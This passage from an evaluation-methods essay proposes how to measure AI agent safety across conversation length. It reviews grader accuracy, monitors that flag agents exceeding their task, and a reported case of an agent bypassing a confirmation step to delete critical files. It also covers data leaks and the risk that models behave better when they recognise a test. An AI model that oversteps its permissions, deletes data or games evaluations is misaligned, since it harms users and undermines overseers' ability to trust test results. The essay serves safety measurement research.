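Kutomanov cites a gap between a model judge's results and a program's, reported in *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models up to ten compatible instructions at once, such as using bullet points or avoiding a certain word. They measured the share of answers that obeyed every instruction, first with a program and then with GPT-4o as the judge. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming the program was always right.

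| Instructions | Answers obeying all, by program | Answers obeying all, by GPT-4o | Failing answers that GPT-4o passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.815 | At least 57% |
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.657 | At least 56% |

Harada and colleagues conclude that the GPT-4o judge inflates scores more as the number of instructions grows. The gap grew from 24 percentage points to 44, but the judge may have missed the same share of failing answers each time, with the gap growing because more answers failed. If the judge never failed a good answer, catching about 43.5% of the failing ones in both cases would account for both gaps. Still, an answer that fails under ten instructions probably breaks more of them and should be easier to catch, so the judge may have become worse at spotting each broken instruction. Kutomanov's own word-replacement test avoids this problem because a program checks every replacement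 equally well wherever it falls.

Graders also have trouble finding where a long run went wrong. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked graders to locate the critical error in failed agent runs, the earliest step where a correct action could have led to success. The baseline methods, which included prompting GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found it in 35% to 50% of short runs and under 15% of long ones. The researchers' own system found it in over 20% of the longest runs.

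Several things besides weaker judgement could lower these scores. Only the exact step counted as correct, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time in a 10-step run and 1% in a 100-step run. Longer runs also contained more mistakes. In a sample of 50 failed runs, the agents made an average of 7.6 mistakes per run and later repaired 62% of those that weren't critical. The software also shortened long transcripts before giving them to the directly prompted models, so some evidence may have been missing.

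Even human annotators agreed less on long runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among three annotators was 0.91 on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120, although code may also be harder to judge. The study doesn't measure sensitivity, since a grader can know that a run failed and still pick the wrong step. Such mistakes would blur a curve of failures by position, so a sudden rise at step 80 might look gradual.

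### How much of the transcript the grader sees

A tester can have the grader judge each turn alone, each turn with the history before it, or the whole transcript at once. Grading turns alone keeps the input short, so the grader should catch openly harmful replies about equally well throughout the transcript. But it misses failures that depend on earlier turns. In one scenario from Zhang and colleagues, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. If the cart contains a milky coffee, confirming the order could harm the customer, but the confirmation looks fine by itself. Such failures can't happen in the first turn because they need some history, so a grader without that history would miss more of them later on.

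Giving the grader the history solves that problem but exposes the grader to dilution, and a flag may still mark the wrong step. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that read coding-agent runs one step at a time, without seeing later steps. A monitor based on GPT-4.1-mini flagged 95% of the runs in which the agent went beyond its authorised task, and 6% of the clean ones. Of its flags on the bad runs, 89% came at the first bad step or within the next three. The runs averaged only about 13 steps, so these results can't show how well the monitor would work at step 100.

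A second monitor, which searched for 847 suspicious text patterns, flagged 86% of the bad runs but also 78% of the clean ones. In bad runs, its first flag came an average of five steps before anything went wrong. Premature flags distort a hazard curve because the first false alarm is counted instead of the real failure. If an agent always failed at step 20 and the grader had a 3% chance of a false alarm at each step, the grader would flag 44% of runs too early, and the curve would show failures from the first step onwards.

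Grading the whole transcript can catch a failure spread over several steps. *AgentDoG* (2026) labels a run unsafe if anything unsafe happens during it, because an agent can make a dangerous tool call and still end with a harmless reply. But a single verdict for the whole run doesn't show where the failure happened, and asking the grader to name the step brings back the difficulty that Qi and colleagues measured. A grader that has seen the ending may also judge earlier steps more harshly than it would have without seeing it.

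Some testers show the grader only the request and the final reply, which can make its sensitivity look far better than it is. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so the grader saw the same text as in the clean run. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Mohammadi recommends reporting the difference between the two rates (s − f in the correction), which was zero for these faults.

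### The first warning and the harmful act

Even a perfect grader needs a rule for deciding at which step a failure occurred. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) marks two points in each of 1,139 simulated agent runs: the earliest observable sign of risk, and the trigger, where continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one example, a tool result shows that some files carry a "critical asset" tag, and the agent later bypasses a confirmation step and deletes them. If the tag appears at step 6 and the deletion comes at step 14, the failure could be recorded at either step. The critical error, as Qi and colleagues define it, could be at a third step, such as one where the agent misread its instructions.

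A violation rate is better counted from the harmful act than from step 6, where the agent can still heed the warning. Counting from step 6 would include runs in which the agent stops in time. The gap between the two points shows how long a monitor has to step in.

Sun and colleagues had 16 models, none newer than 2025, read the runs turn by turn and decide when to interrupt. On average, the models interrupted before the first sign of risk in 47% of runs and too late in under 1%. The low rate of late interruptions is less reassuring than it looks, because every run contained a hazard and a model that always interrupted at the first turn would never be late. GPT-4o did best. In 41% of runs, it interrupted after the first sign of risk but before it was too late, and named the right type of risk. It also wrote the first draft of the labels, which may have helped it, although human checkers agreed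 with 90% of them.

Some early interruptions were reactions to alarming words. When the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from interrupting too early to interrupting at the right time in 10% of all runs. A failure curve built from such flags would partly show where alarming words first appear rather than where the agent does something dangerous.

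## How should a test be built and reported so that it shows safety by position?

Some researchers already ask for safety results by position, and a few publish them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends reporting a histogram of violations by step alongside the share of runs with any violation. Where feasible, it also recommends reporting the number of steps before the first violation and plotting the violation rate against run length.

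A histogram leaves out how many runs reached each step, as does the count of early failures in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. The proposed curves show the effect of a run's total length, not the effect of position within it. The survey's suggested report template has no entry for position.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, account for how many conversations are still going by plotting survival curves over up to ten turns. They trained image-and-text models to resist users who pursue a harmful aim over several messages. By their main definition of failure, 4% of conversations with the original model got through all ten turns without a failure, compared with 71% after training.

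Those figures depend heavily on what counts as a failure. A grader model scored each reply from −3 to 3, and a conversation failed at the first score below 2. The scoring guide gives a 0 or 1 to a refusal with no explanation or alternative, so a curt but harmless refusal counted as a failure. When only scores below 0 counted, which the guide reserves for harmful replies, survival was 9% before training and 80% after. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that longer conversations came with stronger attacks, so the curves can't show the effect of depth alone.

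Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, address a different weakness. One request can lead to many different runs, and a few samples may miss the dangerous ones. Their program explores a tree of possible continuations, drops those that are far less likely than a typical run, and calculates

safety score = (total probability of the safe runs) / (total probability of all runs kept)

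Llama-3.1 70B averaged only 0.88 on requests that four models had all handled safely when the software always picked the likeliest token, so the search finds failures that ordinary tests miss. But the method gives each request a single score, so a leak in the first tool call counts the same as one in the thirtieth, even though the tree contains the position of both. It also counts malformed tool calls as safe, so an incompetent agent can get a better score.

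### A proposed test

The protocol below is a proposal that combines parts of existing tests. In its invented example, an online shop's support agent talks with one customer for up to 40 turns and looks up orders with a tool. The system prompt forbids the agent from disclosing other customers' data. This is a demanding case because Dhodapkar and Pishori found that agents drift into violations more readily on communication and data-handling tasks than on technical ones.

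The tester first names the position variable and the range that matters in use. Here the variable is the turn, and turn 1 (a turn depth of zero) is the customer's first message and the agent's reply. If the shop's records show that 99% of conversations end by turn 40, the tester should test up to turn 40 and report that later turns are untested.

Turns 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 are reasonable points to test. They are closer together at the start, where most conversations take place and several of the earlier studies found the steepest decline. If the results at turns 20 and 40 differ a lot, the tester can add turn 30. The tester should also record how many tokens the agent is reading at each turn.

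### Branching one conversation

The tester records a 40-turn conversation in which the agent disclosed nothing, then copies it as it stood just before each of the five turns. To each copy, the tester adds the same probe, a request for the delivery address of another named customer. The agent can use its tools when it replies. The tester scores the reply and discards the copy. The tester also uses a fresh copy of the shop's database for each probe, because a tool call might change it.

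Branching keeps the probes from affecting one another. If the tester asked all five questions in a single conversation, the refusal at turn 5 would still be in the context at turn 10 and could act as an example, as a single late refusal did in the many-shot experiments.

Other tests already use parts of this method. *BayesBench* (2026), which tracks how a model's beliefs change as evidence arrives, asks the same multiple-choice question after each new piece of information, then removes it from the conversation. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) repeats a conversation word for word up to a chosen turn, changes one item there and lets the conversation continue. It uses another model to keep revising changes that don't alter the first model's behaviour, because its purpose is to find ones that do. To measure a failure rate, a tester has to fix the probes in advance, or the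 rate will partly reflect how hard someone searched for a failure.

The choice of transcript also affects what the result means. Transcripts written by the tested model are closer to its natural behaviour, while shared transcripts make it easier to compare models. In both cases, the results describe an agent that has behaved safely so far. An agent that has already leaked one address may be more likely to leak another, and measuring that requires a separate set of transcripts.

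### Separating turns, tokens and pressure

By turn 40, the agent has been through more exchanges, is reading more text and may have faced more pressure. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge the same problem in their long conversations.

A crossed design varies these factors separately and tests every combination, which here makes eight. The tester prepares conversations that reach turn 5 or turn 40 with either 8,000 or 80,000 tokens in the context, and sets the token count by changing the length of the order records that the lookup tool returns. Each conversation has a neutral version, where the customer asks only about their own orders, and a pressing version, where the customer keeps asking for other people's details in messages of the same length.

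Suppose the neutral conversations lead to disclosures in 1% of cases at 8,000 tokens and 6% at 80,000, whether the probe comes at turn 5 or turn 40. Disclosure then depends on the amount of text rather than the number of turns. If the rate is 6% only at turn 40 with 80,000 tokens, text length and turn count act together. If the rate rises between turns 5 and 40 only in the pressing conversations, accumulated pressure is a better explanation than depth. The added text should be ordinary order records, because Gamage's filler arm showed that the content of extra text can matter apart from its length.

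The full set of eight is needed only at two positions. The other three turns can use the neutral conversation at its usual length, which keeps the test to a manageable size.

### Telling safety from incapacity and forgetting

An agent that can no longer find any customer's address will not disclose one, so a test can mistake inability for safety. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, demonstrate this problem. They tested eight phone-operating agents on 700 moments when the next tap could cause harm, such as a screen asking for payment, and sorted the responses into safe actions, unsafe actions and failures to do anything relevant.

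| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |

The two agents took unsafe actions about equally often, but AutoGLM usually avoided harm by doing nothing relevant. It might become more dangerous if its developers made it more capable.

In a second set of branches in the shop example, the customer asks for their own delivery address, which needs the same lookup but is permitted by the rule. If success on this task falls from 98% at turn 1 to 81% at turn 40, a low disclosure rate at turn 40 is less reassuring. The tester should also separate failed lookups from unnecessary refusals. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, combines both in a single incapability rate, so it would not show whether an agent had become more confused or more cautious.

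A third set of branches repeats the rule just before the probe, to test for forgetting. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, used this comparison in 103 simulated tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to clean an inbox but get approval before deleting anything, then returns to the task after a long, unrelated conversation. The researchers tested short and long histories, each with and without a fresh statement of the rule. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5. The remaining runs didn't complete the task.

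| History | Rule restated? | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 89.3% | 1.0% |
| Short | No | 90.3% | 1.0% |
| Long | Yes | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| Long | No | 76.3% | 12.4% |

Neither a long history nor leaving the rule unrepeated did harm alone, but the two together did. The extra effect of the long history is (12.4 − 1.0) − (1.0 − 1.0), or 11.4 percentage points. A general loss of ability can't explain the harm, because GPT-5.5 completed the task safely about as often in the first three conditions.

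The long histories all had about 6,000 tokens, spread over 56 to 160 turns, so comparing them with short histories can't separate the effect of tokens from the effect of turns. The comparison also covers only two lengths, so it doesn't show where the decline begins.

The reminder has to contain the rule itself. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, a general reminder lowered unsafe completions after a long history only from 31.1% to 28.0%, while restating the rule lowered them to 2.5%. The tester should also include the reminder at turn 1, to see whether it helps even before any history has built up.

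### Recording failures in ordinary runs

Probes measure how the agent responds to a particular request, but not how often such a request comes up or how the agent might leak data without one. The tester therefore also lets the agent handle ordinary conversations from start to finish. For every turn, the record should show whether the agent had already failed, whether it failed at that turn, and whether and why the conversation ended there. Bouke argues that the statistical methods for such data already exist, and that the obstacle is that evaluations seldom record outcomes in this detail.

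The tester needs a rule for deciding when each failure occurs. *DreamGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents, places the failure at the earliest proposed action that would cause concrete harm if the software carried it out. An action that only looks sensitive doesn't count. In the shop, looking up another customer's record might be harmless, but writing a reply that contains that customer's address is a failure.

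By this rule, a disclosure counts even if a filter blocks it. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in one condition, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%. The two rates come from different versions of the simulated environment, so blocking may not explain the whole gap, but counting only completed violations would miss many attempts. A disclosure still counts if the agent apologises in its next message. *SABER* reports such late objections as a separate rate, which would be useful here too.

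When the moment of failure is unclear, *DreamGuard* counts the run in its overall failure rate but leaves it out of the timing statistics. This is sensible, but the moment of failure is probably harder to identify in long runs. If the tester excludes more failures from late turns than from early ones, late turns will look safer than they are. The report should therefore give the number of failures left out of the timing statistics and the lengths of those runs.

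Ordinary conversations also differ in length for reasons the tester doesn't control. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how users' requests develop over a conversation, notes this problem in its own trends by depth and treats them as purely descriptive. To reduce the problem, it follows 187 conversations from a commercial service and 1,283 from a research collection called PRISM through their first five user messages. A safety tester can do the same so that every turn covers the same conversations, although those that last five turns may still differ from those that end after two.

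### Checking the grader at each position

A simple program can grade part of the shop test. The tester fills the database with invented customers whose addresses appear nowhere else, and the program searches each reply for those addresses. The program works equally well at turn 1 and turn 40. Qi and colleagues likewise recommend programs for hard rules and model graders for matters of judgement.

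A program would miss a reply that describes a customer's home as the blue house opposite the station, so the test also needs a model grader. To check the grader, the tester plants 100 such disclosures and 100 harmless replies at each of the five turns and counts how many it classifies correctly. If it catches 90 of the 100 disclosures at a turn, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 83% to 94%. The tester can then use the grader's error rates at each turn to correct the disclosure rate for that turn.

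Planted failures can also show how accurately people locate a failure. *DialFork* (2026) copied dialogues at several turns and inserted a departure from the agent's prescribed procedure at a known point. When human raters confirmed the departure, they identified the exact turn 67% of the time and came within one turn 77% of the time. If the shop's raters did no better, it would be safer to report ordinary failures in bands of several turns.

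### Fitting the hazard

For the ordinary runs, a discrete-time logistic model can estimate how each factor changes the hazard, the chance of a first failure at a given turn. Each turn of each run contributes one row of data until the run fails or ends. For the shop, the model could be

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α(t) + β₁ × log₂(tokens) + β₂ × pressing

h(t) is the hazard at turn t, α(t) sets a separate baseline for each band of turns, and "pressing" is 1 if the customer has been asking for other people's data and 0 otherwise. Each doubling of the tokens in the context multiplies the odds of failure by e^β₁. If the baseline hazard is 0.5% per turn and pressure triples the odds, the hazard rises to about 1.5%, and the share of 40-turn runs with a disclosure from 18% to 45%.

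Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their marshmallow runs, with a separate baseline for every step. But their model gives each factor the same effect on the odds throughout the run, even though their curves show that the child persona mostly raised the early risk in some language models. Testing whether pressure has a larger effect later requires another term in the shop's model, such as β₃ × pressing × log₂(t). The same equation works for the probe results if the chance of disclosure at the probed turn replaces the hazard.

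Results from copies of the same conversation are not independent. For example, one customer's history may make disclosure easier at every turn. The tester should therefore cluster the errors by transcript, treating each transcript and all its branches as one unit when calculating uncertainty.

Shen and colleagues clustered their confidence interval by task, which made it much wider. They ran each of the 103 tasks five times and found that 11.5% of the 515 matched pairs for GPT-5.5 were safe with the rule restated but unsafe without it. The clustered 95% interval was 6.4% to 17.1%, compared with about 8.7% to 14.3% if the pairs had been independent. A sample of about 140 independent pairs would give an interval as wide as the clustered one.

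### How many cases?

Suppose the tester wants to detect a fall in safe replies from 95% at turn 1 to 90% at turn 40. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the number of independent cases at each position is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10] / (0.95 − 0.90)²

which comes to a little over 430. A slightly more exact formula gives 435. Several choices change this number:

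- Repeating each conversation five times is a poor substitute for new ones. If repeats agreed as closely as they seem to in the data from Shen and colleagues, the tester would need about 1,640 runs from 328 conversations to match 435 independent cases.
- Using the same conversations at both turns can help. If every conversation that fails at turn 1 also fails at turn 40, about 150 conversations are enough. If failures at the two turns are unrelated, the number stays near 435.
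- Comparing each of the four later turns with turn 1 creates four chances of a false alarm. A simple correction for this raises the requirement to about 620 cases per position. The tester can avoid most of the increase by naming one main comparison in advance.
- A difference between two differences, such as the extra effect of a long history when nobody repeats the rule, needs about twice as many cases in each combination.

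Detecting rare failures takes even larger samples. If the true failure rate is 1%, a tester will see no failures in 300 cases about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 300 cases does not rule out a rate of about 1%. Qi and colleagues mention teams that accept catastrophic failures in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk cases. Showing a rate below 0.1% at one position takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, so showing it at five positions takes about 15,000.

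Many published tests are far smaller. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), which varies where an agent meets hostile instructions in its tool results, used only 20 trials per depth in one of its experiments. Even with no failures in 20 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 16%. The paper gives an interval for every depth and states that failures at the deepest positions in its main experiment were too few for the standard test of differences.

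### The report table

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the shop might report its probe results. The test used 600 separate conversations, each copied at five turns. The agent had disclosed nothing before the probe in any of them, so all 600 are at risk at every turn. The intervals are Wilson intervals, which remain reliable when failures are rare.

| Turn | Cases at risk | Disclosures | Rate | 95% interval | Rate with rule repeated | Harmless lookup completed |
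|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 2.2% | 0.8% | 98% |
| 5 | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.8% to 2.8% | 1.0% | 98% |
| 10 | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 1.9% to 4.7% | 1.3% | 97% |
| 20 | 600 | 54 | 9.0% | 7.0% to 11.6% | 2.0% | 96% |
| 40 | 600 | 48 | 8.0% | 6.1% to 10.4% | 1.8% | 81% |
| Worst position tested: turn 20 | 600 | 54 | 9.0% | 7.0% to 11.6% | 2.0% | 96% |

Disclosures rise sharply between turns 10 and 20. The agent seems to do slightly better at turn 40, but it also completes fewer harmless lookups there. If it fails to find other customers' addresses as often as it fails at harmless lookups, it discloses something in about 9.9% of the cases where it could, compared with 9.4% at turn 20. The apparent improvement is therefore probably due to failed lookups. Repeating the rule removes most of the increase, so the agent can still follow the rule at turn 20.

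A second table covers 1,000 ordinary conversations. Its rates are per turn, and each conversation counts only until its first disclosure.

| Turns | Conversations at risk at the start | Turns observed | First disclosures | Hazard per turn | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1,000 | 4,700 | 5 | 0.11% | 0.03% to 0.25% |
| 6–10 | 850 | 3,700 | 4 | 0.11% | 0.03% to 0.28% |
| 11–20 | 600 | 4,500 | 9 | 0.20% | 0.09% to 0.38% |
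| 21–40 | 300 | 4,000 | 12 | 0.30% | 0.16% to 0.52% |

These rates are much lower because customers seldom ask for someone else's address. If 2% of turns contained such a request and the agent disclosed the address 9% of the time, the hazard would be 0.18% per turn, close to the figure for turns 11 to 20. A much higher hazard in the ordinary runs would suggest that the agent was leaking data in ways the probe didn't cover.

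The report should also give the model version, the test date and, for each turn, the number of tokens in the context and the grader's error rates. Without the token counts, another company couldn't tell whether turn 40 in the shop resembled turn 40 in its own product.

### Objections

This test costs more than sending 600 requests in fresh chats, but branching limits the extra cost. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the five copies of a conversation contain 71,000 tokens of history. With three sets of branches and 600 conversations, the model reads about 128 million tokens, which would cost about $380 at an illustrative price of $3 per million. Much of this text is repeated, and many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. Writing the conversations, generating the replies, checking the grader and using the crossed design would all add to the cost.

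For comparison, Lin and colleagues' search, which also reuses results for runs that share an opening, took an average of two to six minutes per request, depending on the model. A company with little money could start by testing turns 1 and 40, with and without the rule repeated. That would miss a problem that appears at turn 20 and disappears by turn 40, but would still be more informative than testing turn 1 alone.

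A more serious concern is that the probes are artificial. A customer who has spent 39 turns on a missing parcel doesn't usually ask suddenly where a stranger lives. Real late messages also depend on what came before. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* found that in conversations with at least five user messages, the last one covered a median of about 18% of the whole request's vocabulary. A self-contained probe therefore resembles an opening message more than a late one. It would help to use several probes that follow from the conversation, such as the customer asking whether the parcel went to a named neighbour by mistake. The wording would then vary with the transcript, so the tester would have to use the same mix of probes at every turn.

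Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. This could distort a comparison of positions if they recognise the test more often at some turns than at others. A request for private data looks much like a standard safety test in the first message, but more like real use after 39 ordinary exchanges. Disclosures could then rise with depth because the model was less likely to recognise the test, even if its ability to follow the rule had not weakened.

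The tester can check whether the model's suspicion of being tested falls with depth by asking it, in another set of discarded branches, how likely the conversation is to be a test. For models that show their reasoning, the tester can also count how often the reasoning mentions testing at each turn. Neither check is conclusive, since a model might not report its suspicions. If suspicion did fall with depth, the rate at turn 1 would be misleading, and the higher rate at turn 20 would still be the better guide to what real customers will meet.

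Finally, people who choose between models or approve their release want one number. An average weighted by real use is better than the plain average over the five turns (4.5% in the example), which depends on which turns the tester happened to include. If 40% of requests for other people's data came near turn 1, 30% near turn 5, 15% near turn 10, 10% near turn 20 and 5% near turn 40, the weighted rate would be 2.6%. This figure helps estimate the total number of disclosures, but it hides the risk in long conversations.

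The rate at the worst position tested is a better single number for deciding whether the agent is safe enough to use over the whole range. But it tends to be too high, because it is the highest of several uncertain estimates. If the true rate were 5% at all five turns, the highest of five independent estimates from 600 cases each would average about 6%. The tester can correct this by running the worst turn again on new conversations and publishing the second result.
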